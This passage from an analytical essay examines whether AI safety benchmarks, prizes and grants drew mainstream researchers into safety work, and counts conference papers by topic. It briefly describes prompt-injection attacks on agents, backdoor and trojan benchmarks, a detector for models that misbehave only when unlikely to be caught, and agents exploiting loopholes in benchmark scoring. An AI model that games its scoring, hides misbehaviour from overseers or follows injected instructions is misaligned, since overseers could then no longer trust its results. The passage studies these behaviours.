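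The critics object to what people conclude from a ranking. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a top score on a benchmark cannot establish general ability, because any dataset is finite and reflects the interests and circumstances of the people who made it. Branford and Kraft, who build on that work, cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

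Branford and Kraft also describe the effects of commercial pressure. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the benchmark results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. This weakens the defence of benchmarks as well as what the critics attack, since a ranking means little if each entry combines results from several models under one name.

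The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hardt's evidence is about how models rank, while the critics object when a company or regulator treats a score as proof of reasoning or safety. Averaging makes that riskier, because a method can have an excellent average and still fail on the rare case that kills someone. Birhane and colleagues note that the papers they read gave every test item equal weight without discussing it.

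### What these norms should do to safety research

If a paper's chances depend on a quick comparison with earlier work, some kinds of safety research will be easier to publish than others. How well the evidence supports each expectation varies a good deal:

| Kind of work | Expected effect | Evidence from machine learning in general |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Favoured, because entry is cheap and scores are comparable | Good: researchers concentrate on a few datasets |
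| Automatic graders | Favoured, because human graders cost money and invite dispute | Indirect: Birhane and colleagues found that papers typically used datasets with ready-made answers |
| New methods | Favoured, because they can fill the bottom row of the table | Good: most of the papers Birhane and colleagues read stressed a new method or theoretical result |
| Conceptual work | Disfavoured, because it has no number to report | Moderate: very few of those papers claimed credit for a philosophical argument |
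| Replication | Disfavoured, because it offers no new method | Mixed |
| Negative results | Disfavoured, because the new row is lower than the old one | No direct count |
| Slow case studies | Disfavoured, because one takes the time of several benchmark papers | No direct count |

None of these studies separated out safety papers, so applying their findings to safety is an inference.

Benchmark culture has a mixed effect on replication, in part because it also makes replication easier. In an earlier study that Coakley and colleagues draw on, other researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of fifteen that shared only data. The samples are tiny, but the direction is plausible. From those results and what papers disclosed, Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproducible share of empirical papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, though they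 did not rerun the experiments. Even when a result is easy to repeat, researchers may get little credit for repeating it. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers seldom openly criticised the datasets, methods or goals of earlier ones.

A researcher can sometimes get around the bias toward benchmark gains by changing the form of a finding. Suppose she discovers that a popular trojan detector fails on large models. A paper that only reports the failure is hard to publish. If she also releases the models it failed on as a new, harder test set, she has a benchmark with a low starting score, which is what other researchers want. This works only for findings that can be turned into test items. If she had spent a year working out why one deployed system misled its operators, her findings would be much harder to convert.

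Conferences can also change what they reward. NeurIPS now has separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks and for position papers, which can make an argument without reporting a winning score. Koch and colleagues welcomed the datasets track because it gave credit for work that the field undervalued. But they doubted that credit alone would lead a wider range of institutions to create datasets, since a few wealthy ones produced most of the datasets people used. They wanted funding for researchers elsewhere to build their own.

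## Prizes and grants for safety benchmarks

Since 2022, funders worried about AI have tried to get safety benchmarks built by offering prizes for the best entries or grants to promising teams. The results are evidence about the second premise, that safety problems will attract researchers if they are presented as benchmarks.

### The first contests

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety offered prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for benchmark ideas that could advance research on existential risks from AI. It promised at least $100,000 in total, and up to $500,000 if enough entries were good. Entrants could submit a short write-up instead of a full paper, and they didn't need to build a dataset. Hendrycks was one of the three judges.

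The money came from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. When a reader asked under the Center for AI Safety's announcement whether the contest was still open, someone replied that it was canceled and that its funding was probably gone. The center appears to have awarded nothing. Because the contest ended for lack of money, it provides little evidence about whether people would have submitted good ideas.

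Two other contests from the same period did finish. In the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, much as in the trojan benchmark described earlier, entrants had to pick out the networks with planted triggers. In 2023 the organisers moved to language models, giving entrants the harmful outputs and asking for the hidden triggers that produced them. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the triggers, roughly the same as a baseline that guessed random sentences resembling the examples. Entrants could easily find other inputs that produced the same outputs, so an auditor who finds a working trigger can't assume it is the one the attacker planted. Contests routinely produce negative results like this, which a researcher working alone might struggle to publish.

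The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, the model has to treat π as 462 and give its first digit. Larger models are more likely to answer 3 instead of 4, because they have learned the usual value more firmly. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and none of the larger ones. Google researchers then ran the eleven tasks on bigger models and found that performance recovered on six of them. Most of the winning tasks had therefore measured a temporary weakness and poorly predicted how still larger models would perform.

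### SafeBench

The center tried again in March 2024 with SafeBench, a contest for finished work, using $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The rules in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* required entrants to submit a paper, or a thorough write-up with source code, on a benchmark released after the contest opened. Entrants had to publish their code and data unless the center made an exception for a dangerous capability. To avoid encouraging general advances in AI, the center also required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities".

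According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and how easily others could evaluate the results. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of contests, also lists fine-grained scoring, suitable difficulty and working code as criteria. The competition received nearly 100 entries, and the center announced eight winners in April 2025.

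| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether an agent resists prompt injection while doing its job |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well different backdoor attacks work on language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web software |
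| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that read images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a detector can spot, from a model's internals, that it misbehaves only when unlikely to be caught |
| SAD | $20,000 | Whether a model knows facts about itself and its situation, such as whether it is being tested |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can find and correct errors in biology lab protocols |

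Half of the winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench) measure what a model can do. A model that does better on Cybench is a better hacker, which contradicts the proposal's fourth premise, that a better score means a safer system. These benchmarks can still help with safety, because a developer who sees a model's score rise can restrict access to it. But they can't improve safety the way the proposal imagined, by having researchers compete to raise the score.

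The Center for AI Safety reported that robustness attracted the most entries. Academics already respected robustness, so the prize seems to have drawn most heavily on an established field. The center singled out Poser and SAD as unusual and said it wanted more benchmarks like them.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Much larger sums came from the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks that measure how well agents built on language models perform consequential real-world tasks. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. Cotra (2023) explained in *Two New Requests for Proposals* that some experts thought these systems would soon outdo professionals at almost everything, while others thought they were overrated.

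Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the disagreement about AI risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 7.5% among the third of participants most worried about AI and 0.01% among the least worried third. Yet the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for scores on two popular tests of mathematics and general knowledge. A later project asked whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group put the chance at 28.3% and the sceptics put it at 1%. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on questions like this, where the two sides expect different results, so that the results would force one side to change its mind.

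It therefore gave priority to three properties:

- **Construct validity.** Tasks should come from real professions where possible, because nobody can say what a given score at chess implies about the economy.
- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest should take a human expert several hours or more.
- **A continuous scale.** Partial credit and easier tasks should keep scores from jumping suddenly from very poor to strong.

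To get these properties, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up much of what the Center for AI Safety's design guide had asked for. It would accept ten or twenty tasks instead of thousands, human grading, results that varied from run to run, and tasks that cost thousands of dollars each to run. Such a benchmark may be more informative, but a doctoral student with a small budget can't compete on it. The center hoped to recruit researchers through benchmarks, while Open Philanthropy mainly wanted better measurements.

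Open Philanthropy also ruled out tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, and tests of their values or alignment. It wanted to know how competent an agent was when it did not refuse. Seven of the grants show what it bought:

| Recipient | Amount | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Hacking ability of agents |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting scientific research |
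| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research and development |
| Boston University | $756,396 | Academic machine learning research |
| University of California, Berkeley | $739,866 | Software engineering |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants |

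Together these come to about $8.6 million, a third of the total. Only the Stanford benchmark measures a skill that is plainly dangerous in itself. The others fit the call because Open Philanthropy also wanted warning of mass automation and of AI systems that speed up AI research.

In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine, launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that autumn. The programme funded research on designing systems whose safety can be established with high confidence, so any benchmark would be a by-product.

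### Who takes a prize and who takes a grant

A prize usually pays only the winners, and only after the work is done. SafeBench's $250,000 in prizes averages roughly $2,500 for each of its nearly 100 entries. Cybench's $50,000 prize, split evenly, would give its 27 authors less than $1,900 apiece. That would not cover the work of building a set of 40 hacking exercises, so the entrants needed a salary, a grant or some other reason to do it.

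A prize is open to people a grant committee might overlook, because the judges can look at the finished benchmark instead of the applicant's record. BioLP-bench has a single author, Igor Ivanov, for whom $20,000 is a substantial reward. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's 2022 announcement hoped that large prizes would bring in serious researchers from outside the AI safety community, since earlier, smaller prizes had attracted little outside work. Another supporter complained that few people knew about the contest and suggested spending an extra 10 to 20% of the prize money on advertising to machine learning researchers.

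A grant pays for work in advance, so the funder bears the risk that it produces nothing useful. Open Philanthropy's grants ran from $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years and covered salaries, computing and office costs. Money usually arrived four to six weeks after approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to give grantees free access to its latest released model. From April 2024 applicants could start with a statement of at most 300 words, so applying took little effort, but the funder still had to judge who could deliver. Six of the seven grants in the table went to universities. Some awards took months. The call opened in November 2023, and Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates that award to May 2024.

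It is hard to credit SafeBench with producing its winners, because Invariant Labs, which built AgentDojo with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, had already presented it at NeurIPS 2024, months before the award. Both AgentDojo and Cybench appeared after the contest opened, so the prospect of a prize may have encouraged their makers, but each team could also expect a publication. Cybench may also have had a grant. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $2.9 million for a benchmark of agents' hacking ability under Percy Liang, one of Cybench's senior authors, although the grant notice doesn't name the benchmark. The grant was almost twelve times SafeBench's entire prize fund.

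### What became of Cybench and AgentDojo

Law student Andy Zhang created Cybench with a team of computer science students at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Its exercises come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. By the time the prize was announced, the American and British government AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench to test leading models. Princeton University's *Cybench* page, part of a public leaderboard, lists results for nine agents.

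These users wanted to know how dangerous a model was. Cybench can help them judge that, but it doesn't test whether the model would refuse to help a criminal. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks in this area mainly measure proficiency and neglect when agents ought to refuse. They propose criteria for refusal and a way to test it. Their co-author Zico Kolter was a SafeBench judge.

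In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo to test an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The strongest baseline attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The agent would have looked fairly secure if the institute had tried only the existing attacks. AgentDojo is designed to be extended, so the institute could find this out without building a new benchmark.

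CVE-Bench needed a different kind of repair. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe revising the tasks because agents increasingly find loopholes in benchmark scoring. An agent that takes a shortcut may earn a point for an attack it never carried out. Benchmarks therefore need maintenance after release, and a one-off prize doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

### Do these benchmarks help build stronger agents?

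If the first premise is right and researchers work on whatever they can score, a benchmark of agents' abilities should attract people who make agents more capable. Critics of Open Philanthropy's call pointed to two recipients. Narasimhan develops autonomous agents at Princeton, and Graham Neubig, who leads the Carnegie Mellon project, co-founded All Hands AI, a company that builds a software engineering agent. The critics feared that the grants would subsidise such work as well as give it a target to optimise for.

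Open Philanthropy refused to fund proposals whose main aim was a better agent. But it required every grantee to test at least one "baseline" agent, and it accepted that some projects would improve agent design along the way. The slides from its webinar for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggest keeping some benchmarks private to limit the risk of accelerating AI capabilities. Their main defence is that the benefits of agreement about what AI can do, and of the better governance that might follow, would usually outweigh any acceleration.

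Before opening the call, Ajeya Cotra, who led it, surveyed 47 people who had worked on existential risk from AI for years. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were worth it. Thirty replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative, though eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four who had no idea, thought evaluations might create a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding to alarming results.

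The survey shows that Open Philanthropy wasn't acting against the judgement of most of its peers, but not how much acceleration the benchmarks caused, which nobody seems to have measured. That depends on what would have happened without the grants. AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to test and improve their models at software engineering, so one more benchmark probably made little difference to their speed, and the public might have learned much of what it revealed anyway. Companies had less reason to publish a hard test of hacking, so the Stanford grant probably added more to public knowledge, and perhaps more to the risk.

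The Center for AI Safety has faced a similar choice. While it was asking SafeBench entrants to separate safety from capabilities, it was also collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. Its *Field Building* page lists both projects, and there the center justifies the exam as a way to evaluate future systems, much as Open Philanthropy justified its grants.

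### Calls since 2024

AI companies have also paid for tests. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* (2024) invites outsiders to propose evaluations of dangerous abilities, including deception that could sabotage an organisation's security, as well as measures of scientific skill. In 2025, Amazon ran a contest between ten university teams, in which five built programs to attack AI coding assistants and five built assistants meant to be safe (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues had called for contests of this kind in 2021.

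Open Philanthropy opened a second call in February 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Benchmarks were now one of three areas, alongside the science of evaluation and better model access for outside testers. The *Request for Proposals* puts relevance to global catastrophic risk first among its criteria for new benchmarks, so an ordinary test of office work would be harder to justify than in 2023. By the time applications were due, Open Philanthropy was no longer short of people willing to build benchmarks. In *Evals projects I’d like to see*, published a week before the deadline, a staff member reported many strong benchmark proposals and urged people to apply in the other two areas instead.

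Government institutes still want benchmarks, but they build some of them in-house. In April 2025 the British institute released RepliBench, which tests whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help. That July it opened the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that lists benchmark design alongside subjects such as complexity theory and interpretability. Coefficient Giving closed its general call for AI governance proposals in January 2026 and moved more staff time to finding neglected projects itself.

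## Whether mainstream researchers took up safety problems

According to Premise 2, machine learning researchers will take up safety problems if they can work on them as benchmarks. It is fairly easy to check whether they did, because the conferences publish their accepted papers and a language model can sort tens of thousands of abstracts cheaply. It is much harder to establish why, since several other developments in the same years could also have attracted them.

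### Counting the papers

One count, released in 2026 with its data and code, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 through 2026, apart from NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper from its title and abstract, using supplied definitions of four classes: AI safety, meaning work on advanced models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

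| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers rose about 25-fold. Hendrycks judged about 2% of NeurIPS 2021 papers relevant to safety. That is well above the 0.7% found here for that year, probably because he counted work that this model classified as reliability. Even at 8.3%, the share is far below the 30% that he and Woodside wanted.

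A second count shows a similar rise. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. The sharpest rise was again between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences.

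Silva and Oduro mainly asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics.

### How a language model did the sorting

Keywords are unreliable for identifying safety papers. "Alignment" can mean teaching a model human values or lining up two images, and "bias" can be statistical or social. A language model can usually distinguish these meanings from context, but it makes mistakes, which Silva and Oduro tried to limit by sorting papers in two stages.

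In the first stage, a cheap model sorted each paper into one of four classes much like those above. Unclear papers had to go into ethics or safety, because a later step could remove a paper that didn't belong but couldn't recover one that the model had dropped. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. In the second stage, a model with much longer instructions, including worked examples of borderline cases, classified safety as a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal of each paper. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers where safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

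They then repeated both stages on a sample with a model from another company. On whether to keep a paper at the first stage, the two models agreed 98% of the time. On whether safety was more than a side note, they agreed 85% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. Most papers pass this test, so two careless sorters who passed nearly everything would often agree. Silva and Oduro's figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.72, which gives a kappa of 0.46. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One of the paper's authors reviewed the 34 disagreements on this point and found the original model right in 29.

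This step also matters most for judging whether researchers took up safety or only mentioned it. Both counts rely on titles and abstracts, where authors advertise their work. If authors began adding sentences about safety after 2023 to make their papers look timely, some of the growth would reflect that rather than more safety research. Neither count is a fully independent check on the other, because both used DeepSeek models, similar definitions and many of the same papers.

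### How the definition moves the totals

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 "pure safety" papers, meaning papers whose matching terms all came from the safety list.

That total is close to the others but mostly covers different papers. Silva and Oduro found that Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of the papers in both collections as safety. Silva and Oduro's first-stage model put only 27% of these under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller use a broad definition, in line with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, that includes robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro use the narrower definition in AI companies'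 safety policies, which centres on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Some of the remaining papers only sound like safety papers, such as those on "conservative" reinforcement learning, a training method that avoids untested actions.

By the 2021 roadmap's standard, a paper on making image classifiers cope with fog or snow is safety research. The narrow counts leave out such papers, so they may miss many of the respectable robustness researchers whom Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to reach. Including these papers risks overcounting, because people worked on such problems long before anyone proposed them as a way into AI safety.

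The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects, which includes robustness, explanations of a model's decisions, unwanted bias and some governance research. Staff labelled sample articles by this definition, and the team trained a classifier to label English-language AI articles of every kind in the same way. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and yearly output grew 312% over that time.

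| Count | Years | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 69,290 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | 102,329 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | English-language AI articles | about 45,000 | about 2% |

A broader definition doesn't produce a larger share here because the collections of papers differ. ETO's includes a lot of applied work from outside machine learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers and had no NeurIPS or ICML data for 2025, the year with the most safety papers.

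ETO's guidelines also treat an article as less likely to meet the definition if it bases its case on benchmark gains. This rule matters for testing premise 2 because, although it was meant to keep out ordinary papers on accuracy, it may also exclude some of the work that the 2021 proposal was meant to encourage.

### What the papers are about

The topics are very uneven in size. Silva and Oduro's figures, like those for the three conferences, assign each paper to one main topic.

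| Topic | What researchers do | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand hostile inputs | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their failures | 286 | 422 |
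| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people can't fully check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for skills such as hacking | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Develop theory about goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Limit the damage a hostile model could do | 9 | 2 |
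| Model organisms | Train models to misbehave in order to study them | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Reduce the risk of biological weapons | 3 | 1 |

The four largest topics make up 73% of the safety papers at the three machine learning conferences. The four smallest together have 44 papers, under 2%, which bears on the later question of whether measurable problems crowd out others. These figures cover only main-conference papers. They leave out workshops, preprints, company reports and online forums, where much of the work on control and model organisms appears.

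The two counts differ on which safety topic was largest in the early years. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022 in the count for the three conferences, but interpretability and related work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 in Silva and Oduro's count. The totals for 2020 are small (26 and 34 papers), so classifying a few borderline papers differently could change which topic ranks first.

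Silva and Oduro's later figures are firmer and show a large shift. Interpretability and related work fell to 33% of safety papers by 2025, while work on attacking models, defending them, training them and testing them for threats rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to 0.6%, even though it went from 6 papers to about 8, because the total number of safety papers grew much faster.

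Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. This fits the hope in the proposal that researchers would come to score safety results by machine. But Silva and Oduro did not measure the rate for machine learning papers in general, so the high figure may only reflect how people write papers for these conferences.

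### Who writes them

The safety papers in the three-conference count were also searched for connections to a dedicated safety organisation, training programme or funder, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Papers with no known connection therefore rose from 4 to 804. The search covered only a fixed list of organisations and missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change the result.

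Staff numbers also suggest that mainstream researchers took up safety problems. Organisations that explicitly work on AI safety had roughly 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, according to an estimate based largely on their websites. Over the same period, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Dedicated organisations may have become more productive, but not by enough to explain a fifteenfold rise.

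Most of the universities that publish the most on AI safety are well known in AI. Under ETO's broad definition of the field, Carnegie Mellon published 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494.

It is less clear how deeply mainstream researchers have committed to safety. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors who had written only pure safety papers. Of these, 1,233 had at least two papers in the collection, so about 87% appeared just once. Some were doctoral students who had only begun to publish, and the 2025 conferences missing from the data would have added second papers for others. Still, a single paper, often written with several co-authors, is weaker evidence of commitment than a career spent on the subject.

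### Why the number jumped

Hendrycks et al. published their roadmap in September 2021. A researcher who read it that autumn could have submitted a paper to ICML in January 2022 or to NeurIPS in May. Safety papers at the three conferences increased from 31 in 2021 to 48 in 2022 and 101 in 2023, but their share of all papers rose by less than one percentage point. The share then rose from 1.5% to 4.2% in a single year.

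OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Submissions to ICLR 2023 had closed that September and those to ICML 2023 closed in January, so most of the work in both conferences' papers predated ChatGPT. NeurIPS 2023, with a deadline in May, left researchers a few months to react. The 2024 conferences were the first for which every author could have planned a paper with ChatGPT already in use.

Between 2021 and 2023, safety's share grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached 2.3% in 2024 and 5.3% in 2026, but the actual shares were 4.2% and 8.3%. After 2024, growth fell back to about 1.4-fold a year. The early numbers are small enough that the trend could easily be off, but most of the departure from it came in 2024. A roadmap that spread gradually through reading lists and seminars would more likely have produced a smooth curve.

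Supporters of the proposal can reasonably reply that Hendrycks and Woodside expected returns to come slowly, through datasets and trained students. Someone has to build a benchmark before others can use it, and a three-year gap between the roadmap and its results is not implausible. The dates are consistent with this explanation but give no particular reason to believe it.

**Usable language models.** Researchers could attack a chat model without special equipment, by typing a harmful request and reading the reply. When companies released models whose internal settings anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama series, university groups could also retrain them and study how they worked internally. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training to the deployment of chat models. Language models also drew researchers into neighbouring subjects. ETO's *Announcing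 Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%.

**Relabelling.** Some of the jump may come from the sorting rules. Silva and Oduro count robustness to attack as reliability when the target is a narrow image model and as safety when it is a language model, so a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would move into the safety category without any change of interest. Much older work could also be relabelled as safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that they found in searches up to November 2023. The number of papers had been growing since 2016, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a standard concern in machine learning. Under a broad definition, safety research was growing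 well before ChatGPT. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* describes safety as growing much faster than AI research as a whole, which more than doubled in that period.

Grants and prizes for safety were larger by 2024, but direct grants explain little of the growth in safety research. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available, about 5%. The next, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Growth was also fast in countries where the best-known safety funders are less active. ETO's broad count rose 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024, against 66% in the United States, although research of every kind was expanding quickly in China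 and India. Money could still have mattered indirectly, if a grant paid for a dataset that hundreds of people without grants went on to use.

Public concern may have drawn mainstream researchers to safety. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The British government held an international summit on AI safety that November. Doctoral students could soon raise the subject without seeming eccentric. If the statement did attract researchers, Hendrycks helped bring them in, but not through benchmarks.

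ETO found that the average safety article had received 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Researchers with no view on AI risk would have a career reason to notice the difference. But it can't explain why people moved into safety in 2024 and not earlier, and part of it may exist because safety was already growing, with many new papers citing earlier ones.

The arrival of usable language models fits the timing and the change in topics better than any other single cause. Relabelling and public concern probably added to the jump, but nobody can tell from these counts how much each contributed.

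### Where benchmarks fit

If benchmarks were the main thing attracting researchers, topics with good benchmarks should have grown while the others stayed small. Red-teaming fits this pattern. From 2023 researchers could compare attacks on shared lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and later HarmBench, and report how often each attack got a model to comply. Adversarial robustness already had standard image tests and a public leaderboard. Papers on alignment training could report how often people, or a model used in their place, preferred the new model's answers to the old one's.

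Interpretability does not fit this pattern. It is the largest topic in both counts, yet for most of this period it had few shared benchmarks and no leaderboard that the whole field accepted. Researchers took it up anyway, perhaps because the models were interesting to look into and small ones took little compute to study.

Interpretability researchers kept measuring their results, however. About 135 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers used no automated metric. Even if all of these were interpretability papers, at least 82% of the interpretability papers would still have used one. For example, a researcher can show how much removing part of a model lowers its accuracy on a task. This gives reviewers a number, although nobody can rank it against the number in another paper. This suggests a weaker version of premise 2, in which newcomers need a problem that yields quantitative results quickly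 but don't need an agreed test.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are an exception in the other direction. The topic consists largely of building tests, and funders were asking for them, but it produced only 55 papers at the three machine learning conferences. As with Cybench, academics have little reason to compete for a higher score, and many of the tests' users are companies and government institutes that publish results in their own reports.

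Benchmarks also tended to come after the models. Nobody could write a useful test of attacks on chatbots until there were capable chatbots to attack. It is plausible that language models brought people into safety research, and that benchmarks then influenced which problems they chose and how they wrote up the results. That role is important but smaller than the one the proposal gave benchmarks.

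### What would separate the causes

Someone could first check how much of the rise was simply the rise of language models. Let $N$ be the number of accepted papers, $S$ the safety papers among them, and $L$ the papers on language models. Let $S_L$ be the safety papers on language models and $S_O$ the safety papers on other systems. Then

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{L}{N}\cdot\frac{S_L}{L} + \frac{S_O}{N}$$

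Suppose, for illustration, that language model papers went from 10% to 30% of accepted papers, while the share of them that concerned safety stayed at 13%. Safety papers about language models would triple from 1.3% to 3.9% of accepted papers, without language model researchers becoming any more interested in safety. If $S_L/L$ had risen instead, something would have drawn those researchers to safety in particular, such as public concern, money or new benchmarks. The language models that sorted the papers by topic could also count $L$ with little extra work.

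Researchers could estimate a benchmark's effect by comparing two similar topics, only one of which gained a widely used benchmark in a given year, and checking whether the number of papers on that topic grew faster afterwards. But people build benchmarks for subjects they already expect to become popular, so a fair comparison would need topics that were growing at the same rate beforehand. There may not be many such topics, because so few safety papers were published before 2023.

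Publication records could show where the newcomers came from. If most first-time safety authors in 2024 had earlier written about attacks on image classifiers, the jump would look more like researchers changing targets than changing fields. That would be a partial success for the 2021 roadmap, which already treated such attacks as a safety problem. It would also help to know how many of these first papers used a benchmark built by safety researchers, and how many cited the roadmap.

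Records don't show why researchers chose a topic, so someone would also have to ask them. One student may choose jailbreaks because a leaderboard exists, while another chooses the topic out of worry about misuse and only then looks for a benchmark to satisfy reviewers. Their papers could look identical, but only the first student's choice would support premise 2.

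## Small image perturbations as a stand-in for real attacks

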